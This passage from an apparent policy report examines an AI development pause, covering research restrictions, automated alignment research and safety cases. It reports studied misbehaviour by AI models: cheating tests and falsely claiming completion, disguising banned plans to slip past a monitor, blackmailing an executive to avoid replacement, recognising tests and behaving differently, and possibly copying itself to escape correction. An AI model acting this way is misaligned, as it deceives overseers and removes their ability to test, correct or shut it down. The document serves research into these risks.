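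A secret government laboratory would be much harder to detect. *The Closing Window* points out that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research. In his talk, Scher said that verifying the research ban was one of the plan's big uncertainties.

Automation could make the number of researchers almost irrelevant. Once AI systems can do AI research, a secret project needs computing power but not rare experts, and it can run as many copies of the system as its chips allow. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do this. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. Inspectors would therefore have to watch what AI systems do as well as what people do. Scher sees an advantage in this, because close surveillance of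 software raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of people.

### Why safety work can make AI more capable

Training from human feedback is the best-known alignment method that also made AI more useful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model had learned less about the world but was better at doing what people asked. A regulator who measured capability by usefulness might have banned the method, because it made a model more useful than one over a hundred times its size, while a regulator who measured knowledge might have allowed it.

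Interpretability research can also make models more capable. Researchers who find out how a model stores facts or where its reasoning goes wrong may be able to stop it from deceiving people, but they may also be able to train a smarter one. A developer who discovers that half of a model's components do nothing useful can save a lot of computation.

Evaluations can advance AI capabilities, though they seem safer because testing a model need not change it. A good test of a dangerous ability gives developers a score to improve. Evaluators also have to find out the most a model can do, so they look for prompts, tools and further training that improve its performance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at something critical. An evaluator could discover such a method while testing a model.

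In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure how far tests of safety overlap with tests of ability. They collected many language models' scores on standard ability tests and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to a single number, a weighted combination chosen to account for as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated the rank correlation between this number and the models' scores on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

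Several popular safety tests correlated strongly with general ability, including ratings of how well chatbots satisfied users, questions about ethics, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks correlated much more weakly with ability. More capable models were rated more dangerous on tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

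These correlations show that a model can score better on some safety tests simply because it is more capable, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. They do not prove that working on truthfulness makes a model more capable. Ren and colleagues recommended tests that separate safety from general capability. The models they studied are now old, and the exact correlations may not hold for systems that work alone for hours, but the warning still applies to any agreement that exempts whatever researchers call safety research.

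Some later work suggests that researchers can often separate safety research from capabilities research in practice. The safety vectors in *Turning the Spell Around* made models safer but slightly less useful, so they would do little to help build superintelligence. Fixing loopholes in training tasks is harder to classify, because a model that can no longer cheat may become more honest but may also become more capable by learning to do the task properly.

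### Four ways to draw the line

A ban by topic is the easiest to follow, because researchers would know before starting whether a project was allowed. The agreement could, for example, prohibit new model designs and permit interpretability. But people would relabel their projects, and a project's topic is a poor predictor of what it will produce. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on machine translation, so a committee might well have approved the project as a specific application.

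One proposal for improving the topic rule is to ban any system that still works well when applied to a different field. This would allow a program that predicts how proteins fold and ban one that predicts text. It would also severely damage alignment research, because a good alignment method ought to work whatever the model is doing, so the rule would most clearly ban the best methods.

Article VIII mostly restricts research based on its expected effect. This criterion comes closest to the purpose of the ban, because it allows safety research with little effect on capabilities and prohibits dangerous work whatever it is called. Its weakness is that someone has to predict the effect, and Scher admits that the consequences of research are inherently hard to foresee. The agreement also does not define how large an improvement must be to count as "significant" or "dramatic".

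To help decide borderline cases, the technical body could train two copies of a small model, one with the new method and one without, and compare them on tests of safety and ability. Suppose the method halves the rate of deception and saves 2% of the computation needed to reach a given ability. A reviewer could reasonably approve it, because even ten such methods would together save less than a fifth of the computation, whereas ordinary progress saves two-thirds in a year. The comparison would miss effects on capabilities that appear only in large models, so approval would have to be provisional.

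Regulators could also allow any research that uses less than a set amount of computing power. This is cheap to enforce and gives alignment researchers a lot of freedom. But about half the innovations Barnett studied would have stayed under a limit of eight H100s. A compute limit can also stop harmless work. For example, an interpretability team might need a large cluster to study the inside of a very large existing model, even though it trains nothing.

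The remaining option is to let the research go ahead and control who sees the results. Scientists would submit their papers to reviewers before publication, and anything dangerous would stay secret. The United States has classified information about nuclear weapon design by default since 1946. Secrecy would slow the spread of a dangerous discovery while preserving what it teaches about alignment. But useful AI methods are often small ideas that a person can remember and repeat, so they are hard to keep secret. The researchers and their government would also still have the method, which other governments would not like.

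Secrecy is a particular problem when the aim is to end a halt. MIRI's suggested conditions for ending a halt include a strong record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. Scientists can't form a trustworthy consensus about results they aren't allowed to read. Any secret alignment research would need a large group of reviewers with security clearances from several countries, including people who doubt that it works.

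A combination of rules would probably work better than any single one. The agreement could permit a published list of alignment topics by default, use small-scale comparisons to judge new training methods, and limit secrecy to the few results that would clearly help someone build a more powerful system. Controlled status would suit much of the remaining research because it lets work continue while inspectors monitor it.

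### Six projects under Article VIII

The table applies the agreement's present wording to six invented projects.

| Project | Relevant wording | Likely result | Open to dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computation | Dramatically reduces the computation needed | Prohibited | No |
| Software for training large models over home internet connections | Training outside monitored facilities | Prohibited | No |
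| A model that finds tumours in medical scans | Specific application | Permitted | Hardly, unless the method also works for general AI |
| A detector that reads an existing model's internal activity for signs of deception | None directly | Permitted | Yes, if developers could use it to train better models |
| A new form of training from human feedback | Significantly increases capabilities | Controlled or prohibited | Yes |
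| A test of whether a model can do AI research, using the best available prompts and tools | Safety evaluations, but also increased capabilities | Permitted or controlled | Yes |

The serious disputes all concern safety work. The deception detector is the least disputed case, because a researcher who only reads a model's activity does not change its weights. Using the detector to train the model would be a new training method, and in a mid-sized run it would have to be on the approved list.

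Supporters of the new form of human feedback could argue that it makes a model obey instructions it already understands. Opponents could cite OpenAI's 2022 results. The wording does not settle the argument because it leaves unclear whether a model that uses its abilities better counts as more capable. Controlled status would be a reasonable compromise, but a cautious committee might prefer a ban, since its members would be blamed for a dangerous discovery, while nobody would notice if a ban kept an alignment method from being developed.

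Evaluators could publish existing models' scores so that governments know how dangerous the models are, but keep the prompts and tools that produced those scores secret.

### Scientific freedom and state power

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here only because they see no other way to prevent superintelligence, and they want the ban to be as narrow as possible.

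Such a ban might also be unconstitutional in the United States. The First Amendment protects speech, which can include scientific papers and computer code. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule. A later dispute over publishing encryption software never reached the Supreme Court either. Scher concluded in his talk that the legality of such bans remains ambiguous.

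Governments could start with measures milder than a ban, such as withholding funding. The United States did this in 2014 for certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Withholding funding would work less well for AI, because private companies pay for most frontier research. Supporters of a ban can cite biological weapons, which states have long forbidden people to develop, while critics can cite encryption, which American export rules treated as a weapon until 1996 and which is now in every phone. AI has enormous commercial uses, as encryption does, but one serious failure could kill a great many people, as with biological weapons.

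The objection about state power is harder to answer. Scher's measures include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors, sting operations, and secure offices where phones are banned. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Protecting whistleblowers is much less intrusive, and gives a government far less power over people, than reading every message a scientist sends.

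Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest guarding against abuse of the agreement through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their comparison is a good reason to accept some new powers if superintelligence is close, but it does not justify any particular power, and it does little to persuade people who think superintelligence is far away.

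The safeguards also protect researchers better from foreign governments than from their own. A researcher's home state may oversee interviews by foreign officials, but the agreement also requires that state to track researchers and punish violations. A government that wanted to silence a critical scientist could classify the scientist's work as restricted, particularly if the category were vague. Precise wording would make that harder and would let alignment researchers know what they may do, so both they and civil libertarians have an interest in a shorter, clearer list of banned work.

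## Whether AI systems can do the alignment research

If AI systems can do most alignment research, a pause can be short, but it can't start until systems capable of that research exist. If humans have to do the research, waiting for stronger AI before pausing adds danger and little benefit, so the pause should start early and last much longer.

In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work under human direction. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer exists, wanted to build a system that could study and direct other AIs as well as the team could, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Alignment researchers already use AI to write code. Carlsmith imagines much fuller automation in *AI for AI safety*, with AI systems proposing ideas, criticising them, running experiments and interpreting results.

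### A short pause late or a long one early

Thomas Kwa thinks good management matters much more than the length of a pause. If governments imposed a pause late in AI's development, he would prefer one year with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research in charge to three years under the average head of an AI company. By then AI would be doing most of the safety research, and the speed of that research would depend on how capable an AI people could trust and how well they understood its findings. Kwa thinks good management could make the research more than ten times faster, whereas making a pause ten times longer would take immense diplomatic effort. Someone who replied to him went further and preferred one such year with near-superintelligent AI to 100 years with AI held at its current level.

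The managers Kwa describes would use the most capable systems that were not misaligned, even if that meant leaving the newest generation idle. They would monitor those systems closely and use the resulting research to make stronger ones safe. They would also have to prevent theft, because a thief who got ahead could force everyone to end the pause.

He illustrates the choice with three imaginary systems. One makes research 10 times as fast and carries a 0.2% risk of existential catastrophe each year. The next makes it 20 times as fast with a 1% annual risk, and the strongest makes it 40 times as fast with a 5% annual risk. The table shows the chance of finishing before either a catastrophe or the collapse of the pause if alignment needs a century of work at unaided human speed.

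| System | Years needed | Pause never collapses | 2% chance of collapse a year | 10% chance of collapse a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 times as fast | 10 | 98% | 80% | 34% |
| 20 times as fast | 5 | 95% | 86% | 56% |
| 40 times as fast | 2.5 | 88% | 84% | 68% |

On these numbers, using strong AI is worth the risk only because a pause could collapse. If a pause were certain to hold, the safest plan would be to use no AI at all, although people would keep dying of other causes for a century.

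The numbers are also based on the assumption that AI speeds up every part of the research. If humans had to do even a tenth of it at their own pace, the strongest system would need over 12 years instead of two and a half, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be 47%. The weakest system would need 19 years, with a risk of about 4%.

Kwa lists several ways he could be wrong:

- Pausing early, before AI poses much risk, might cost little.
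- AI might become dangerous before it speeds up research much, so that a pause has to come early.
- Safety research might need humans because its results are harder to verify, even after AI has automated capability research.
- The heads of AI companies might manage safety research well, because their experience with capability research carries over.
- An indefinite pause might be easy once everyone sees that the danger is imminent.

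Kwa thinks current evidence mostly rules out AI becoming dangerous before it is useful. In his view, models' skill at programming and mathematics is improving faster than their behaviour is worsening or their ability to carry out covert sabotage is growing. A critic answered that the harmlessness of current models is weak evidence about a model that could double the speed of research on aligning superintelligence. Kwa said he would change his mind if AI's judgement about research stopped improving while its misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face, which is some evidence that misbehaviour is becoming more serious.

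### The case for automation

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes the fullest case for automation. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and use it to speed up the rest of the work. An alignment MVP might also succeed where humans alone would fail.

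Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to take control from humans could do alignment research at this level, so somebody will probably have a capable enough system before it is too late. The difficulty is getting it to do the work safely, since a system with its own goals might sabotage the research or pretend to be less capable than it is.

How far people can automate alignment research depends on how well they can check it. Benchmark scores are easy to check. Experiments and proofs are harder, but scientists have a good record of judging them. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, where people can't run a decisive test and must rely on reasoning, as in philosophy. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

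This order is sensible, but capability research may still be easier to automate. A commenter on the forum version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by something as simple as revenue, whereas measuring alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. Developers can also recover from a failed capability project and try again.

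Carlsmith thinks automating alignment research has "a real shot", but only if developers give it enough time, staff and computing power. So he still wants them to be able to slow down. If even excellent automated research couldn't solve alignment, it could at least produce evidence of that, which would help persuade people not to build superintelligence.

### MIRI's reasons for doubt

Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today. But they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, for two reasons.

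Early AI systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly. Stronger systems would have a better chance, but building them is more dangerous. Early systems may also be untrustworthy. Either they would have to be aligned already, or people would have to control them well enough to get useful work from misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think neither is likely, and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either.

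For automation to work, AI has to become useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Rogero (2025) argues in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* that there will be no such period. Shlegeris summarised the argument in a comment: a system capable enough to help will realise that it is misaligned, and so it won't help. But people might still get good work from an unwilling system if they could check the results, and research on controlling AI relies on this hope. The hope is much weaker for conceptual research, where results are hardest to check.

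Simon Lermen's *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* argues that AI would have to become good at alignment long before it became an existential danger, and that progress may be too fast for this. Programs that play Go reached superhuman strength within days or hours, and a single training run might produce a similar jump in general ability. Go is well suited to fast progress, though, because a program can play itself endlessly and the winner is always clear. A commenter on the post thought critics should judge the plan to use AI for alignment research on the assumption that a company or government is really trying and has some lead time. A pause is one way to provide that time.

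### Research that looks right

AI could also mislead researchers without intending to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, examines what could go wrong even without sabotage. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next and to estimate the chance that the next is "scheming", meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own.

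Tasks can be crisp, such as proving a theorem, or fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people consistently misjudge. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a future superintelligence may well be one of them.

Training that rewards human approval teaches AI to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Current models already misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished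 29% of the time.

Another danger is that many studies might share the same mistake. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and that each of ten tests detects a schemer half the time and never flags an honest model. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has only a 0.1% chance of being a schemer. But if there is a 10% chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets every schemer pass, the chance is about 9%. A thousand more tests with the same possible flaw would barely change it. AI systems could produce those tests very quickly, but copies of one model are likely to share flaws.

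Human researchers make errors too, and science usually corrects them eventually. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether" after experiments failed to find it. But researchers might discover an error about whether a superintelligence is safe only when the system causes a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to improve AI's judgement on such tasks. Developers could train it on similar tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over, or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate it. Neither method is ready. Until one is, a very short pause would leave people too little time to check AI's research. If AI did a century of research in a year, they would have only that year to check it.

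### Ten problems with a score

In two studies from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did well on research problems that had a score and badly on those that didn't.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the Anthropic experiments in which Claude looked for training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each kind, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results.

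Each agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use any test questions for training.

A separate program then measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on just one benchmark. The program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

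For seven of the failures, Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in AI safety, had written a paper on one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures after an average of 6.4 hours. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the humans earned $150 an hour.

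The contest favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each score, while the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is. Another comparison better shows how much guidance the agents need. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction.

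But humans had already done the part of the research that is hardest to score, which was choosing the ten failures and validating the benchmarks. This mattered because when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests. The agents also relied heavily on known approaches. For flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one published idea.

The study shows that AI can quickly find fixes for failures that people know how to measure, which would be valuable during a pause. It does not show that AI can discover a new kind of failure or tell when a benchmark has stopped measuring the right thing. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when an AI works independently for days, which would make each experiment far slower.

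The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but sometimes they disguised a banned plan to get it past the monitor. None of the methods Anthropic reports came from an attempt caught cheating. However, Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4.8 also did the final check for cheating, so the check may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

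### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agents could not look up the answers, and those researchers could judge the results.

For each of two research questions, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running itself, chips for experiments, and web access. One question, which is close to alignment, was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

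The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering without help, fixing broken servers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. They also found something interesting about personas: training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

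The agents showed poor judgement when their first ideas did not work. They tested promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their papers were not good enough. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

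Viet Nguyen, a co-author, called the conclusion about detectors "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. In alignment research, it would be a similar leap to conclude that a model is honest because a few tests found no deception, and the mistake could be disastrous. Nguyen could see the mistake about detectors because he had spent months on the same question, an advantage nobody will have with a question that no human has answered.

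The agents' failures were apparently honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This supports Bowkis and colleagues' view that AI research can go wrong without sabotage.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the result was specific to one model, and it made many of the same mistakes. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had limited its use for frontier AI research. Companies have since released stronger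 models. The study is therefore good evidence about what AI could do in mid-2026, but weak evidence about its abilities in 2028.

### What an early halt would freeze

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to stop development before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research. People could still use existing models, so a halt would not end automated alignment research. Each training run in Anthropic's study used thousands of times less computation than the draft allows without permission. Similar work could continue unless the committee in charge of restricted research banned the new training methods that came out of it.

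After an early halt, researchers could still use AI for engineering and for improving a score, but they would lack the better judgement that stronger models might bring. Supporters of a later pause think this loss is too great, because humans would have to supply that judgement at their own speed. Carlsmith doubts that the world can sustain a long global pause. If it can manage only a short one, the chances of success depend largely on whether AI can safely do the research.

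Supporters of an early halt answer that systems with better judgement will also be harder to check and more dangerous if they are misaligned. They add that anyone who waits for the best moment to stop may miss it. The same systems could speed up capability research. Even the commenter who preferred a late one-year pause to an early 100-year one thought it would be extremely hard to stop every organisation from setting its AI to improve itself during that year.

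Plan A is meant to get the benefits of both by slowing development first and then stopping at about the level of the best human experts. Kwa suggests an alternative: making AI better at alignment research without making it more dangerous. He says training on examples of good alignment work might double its research speed while leaving it equally safe. MIRI's draft allows some further training of existing models, so researchers could try this even during an early halt if the committee approved.

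Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test on each new generation of models would show whether AI's research judgement is improving. If the models wrote papers good enough to publish and misbehaved less often, the case for a late pause would be much stronger. If judgement improved only in models that were also better at deceiving their testers, it would be hard to defend waiting for those models.

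## What evidence would show that resuming is safe

Whether people or AI systems do the research, somebody has to decide at the end of a pause if the results are good enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power make such decisions using safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, which includes training a model and fitting its safeguards. A pause needs this wider version because a capable model can do harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

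### What a safety case contains

A safety case has a scope, an objective, evidence and arguments. For a resumed training run, the scope might be one model, trained with a stated amount of computing power in an isolated cluster until the next review. The objective might be to keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in a thousand. The evidence would include test results and security audits, and the arguments would explain why that evidence shows the objective is met.

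A written safety case lets critics challenge a particular step in the argument, which is hard to do when a company only announces that it is confident. A safety case also applies only within its scope, so a developer that doubles the computing power or gives the model internet access has to make a new one.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types, in the order in which developers will need them as AI becomes more powerful:

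- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: safeguards would stop it, which holds only until the system can defeat them.
- Trustworthiness: the system would behave well even though it could do great harm.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have reason to believe, vouch for its safety.

Deference moves the problem to the AI advisers, since someone must first show that they are trustworthy.

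Inability arguments are the easiest to make. A model that can't complete any step of an attack can't complete the attack. But OpenAI could not make this argument about hacking once it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level. The argument is even harder to make when resuming after a pause, because the point of resuming is to build more capable systems. It also assumes that the model tried its best in the tests, so it could be wrong if the model hid its abilities.

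Developers would have to notice when an inability argument had stopped being true. In its November proposal for limits on superintelligence, OpenAI suggested setting thresholds by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

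As arguments from inability and control weaken, the safety case has to rest more on trustworthiness, where methods are least developed. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy of that year, which required an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and so depends heavily on isolation.

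### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, three days before it ended its September pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The documentation covers alignment training, isolation and live monitoring.
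2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. A research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. If a new finding could invalidate the case, the company starts its plan for pausing every run that the finding affects.

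Auditors would get enough access to check the claims, and the leader of a training run would answer for its safety case in performance reviews.

This is much better than resuming when the company feels confident, because someone has to write down the reasons and someone else has to look for mistakes in them. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate case for using or releasing the model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. By November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

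In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of where it is today, but that even following all of them would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count it as an incident when a model attempts something forbidden and fails, or gives up for tactical reasons. This change would be valuable because a blocked attempt shows not only that the safeguards worked, which supports a control argument, but also that the model would try, which is evidence against trusting it.

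### The British institute's sketch

Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on trustworthiness arguments for some years. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it contributed to Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, which examined how a developer might argue that a model is not hiding its abilities and goals.

In 2025 Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which two copies of a model argue over an answer and a judge rewards the more convincing one. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Their argument that the agent is safe to use has four steps:

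1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is honest most of the time.
3. It will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The work it does can tolerate a few errors.

Researchers can measure the first step directly. The second needs theory, since persuasive dishonesty might also produce high scores. The third requires training to continue during use, and the fourth limits what the agent may do. A large research programme might tolerate an occasional false result, but a single error could be fatal if the agent alone decided whether to build superintelligence. Buhl and her colleagues offer a sketch and a list of research problems, so nobody could use their work to end a pause yet. However, it shows what the research would have to supply, which MIRI's suggested condition of a good record on alignment problems does not.

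### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a developer tests a model in 10,000 independent trials and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* per trial, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. For any large number of trials *n* without a failure, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

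A rate of 0.03% would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate might be much lower, or zero, but these trials can't establish that. The developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses. Running that many may be possible for short answers, but not for tasks that take days.

It is also hard to make the trials independent. A developer might write 100 scenarios and test 100 variations of each. If the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the 10,000 results count as only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 3%.

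The bound also covers only conditions like those in the tests. After its tests missed faults in the long-running model, OpenAI concluded in July that evaluations should match the kind and length of work a model will really do (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The first more capable model after a pause will do work that no earlier model could do, so nobody will have a record of faults in that work to base such tests on.

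Failed tests are much easier to interpret than passed ones. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done. OpenAI decided against releasing the model without needing three billion trials.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human baseline scored 92%.

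In that experiment, models were asked directly about being tested, but they also mention it unprompted. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. The true rate of suspicion could be higher, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. In early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so many such remarks from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

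Models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which models could blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the cases where it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. The comparison is imperfect, because the model may have judged the more tempting versions of the story to be more realistic. Still, an eightfold difference is a good reason not to assume that models will behave in real use as they do in tests they can recognise.

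Training a model not to misbehave can also make it more aware of being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced the covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

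If a model recognises nine in ten of the 10,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion uses. If it recognises every trial as a test, the trials provide no upper bound.

In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which a run is blocked. More realistic tests would also help, but researchers can't give a model a real opportunity to seize control of a data centre to see whether it would.

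### The first system that people could not correct

Developers now rely on being able to fix a model after a test exposes a fault. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a plan for doing this. A developer would run about six largely separate kinds of test during training, including audits of the model's internal activity and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If any test showed a warning sign, the developer would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Monitoring after release would catch some of what the tests missed.

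The plan is for systems at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expects the plan's assumptions to start failing with systems that reason about AI safety much better than people do, because these systems might get around the tests in ways no human tester had thought of.

A future system might also be able to prevent its own correction, for example by copying itself elsewhere. The developer would never have tested a model in that position. Earlier models could have behaved well because they were safe or because misbehaving would have achieved nothing, and the results would look the same. A long record of good behavior is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about the first model able to prevent its own correction.

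Taking small steps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a badly aligned one may try something foolish and fail before a successor could succeed. This requires that the pause end in stages and that badly aligned models don't wait until they are strong enough to succeed.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could help because a model's internal activity may be harder for it to disguise than its words. In the most relevant result on evaluation awareness, Anthropic found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to the idea that a situation was fake or a test. When Anthropic suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some conditions. Testers can use this method to estimate how a model would act if it did not suspect a test, but they have to find all the relevant patterns,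 and suppressing them may impair the model in other ways.

Researchers can also build lie detectors. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained simple detectors, called linear probes, on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

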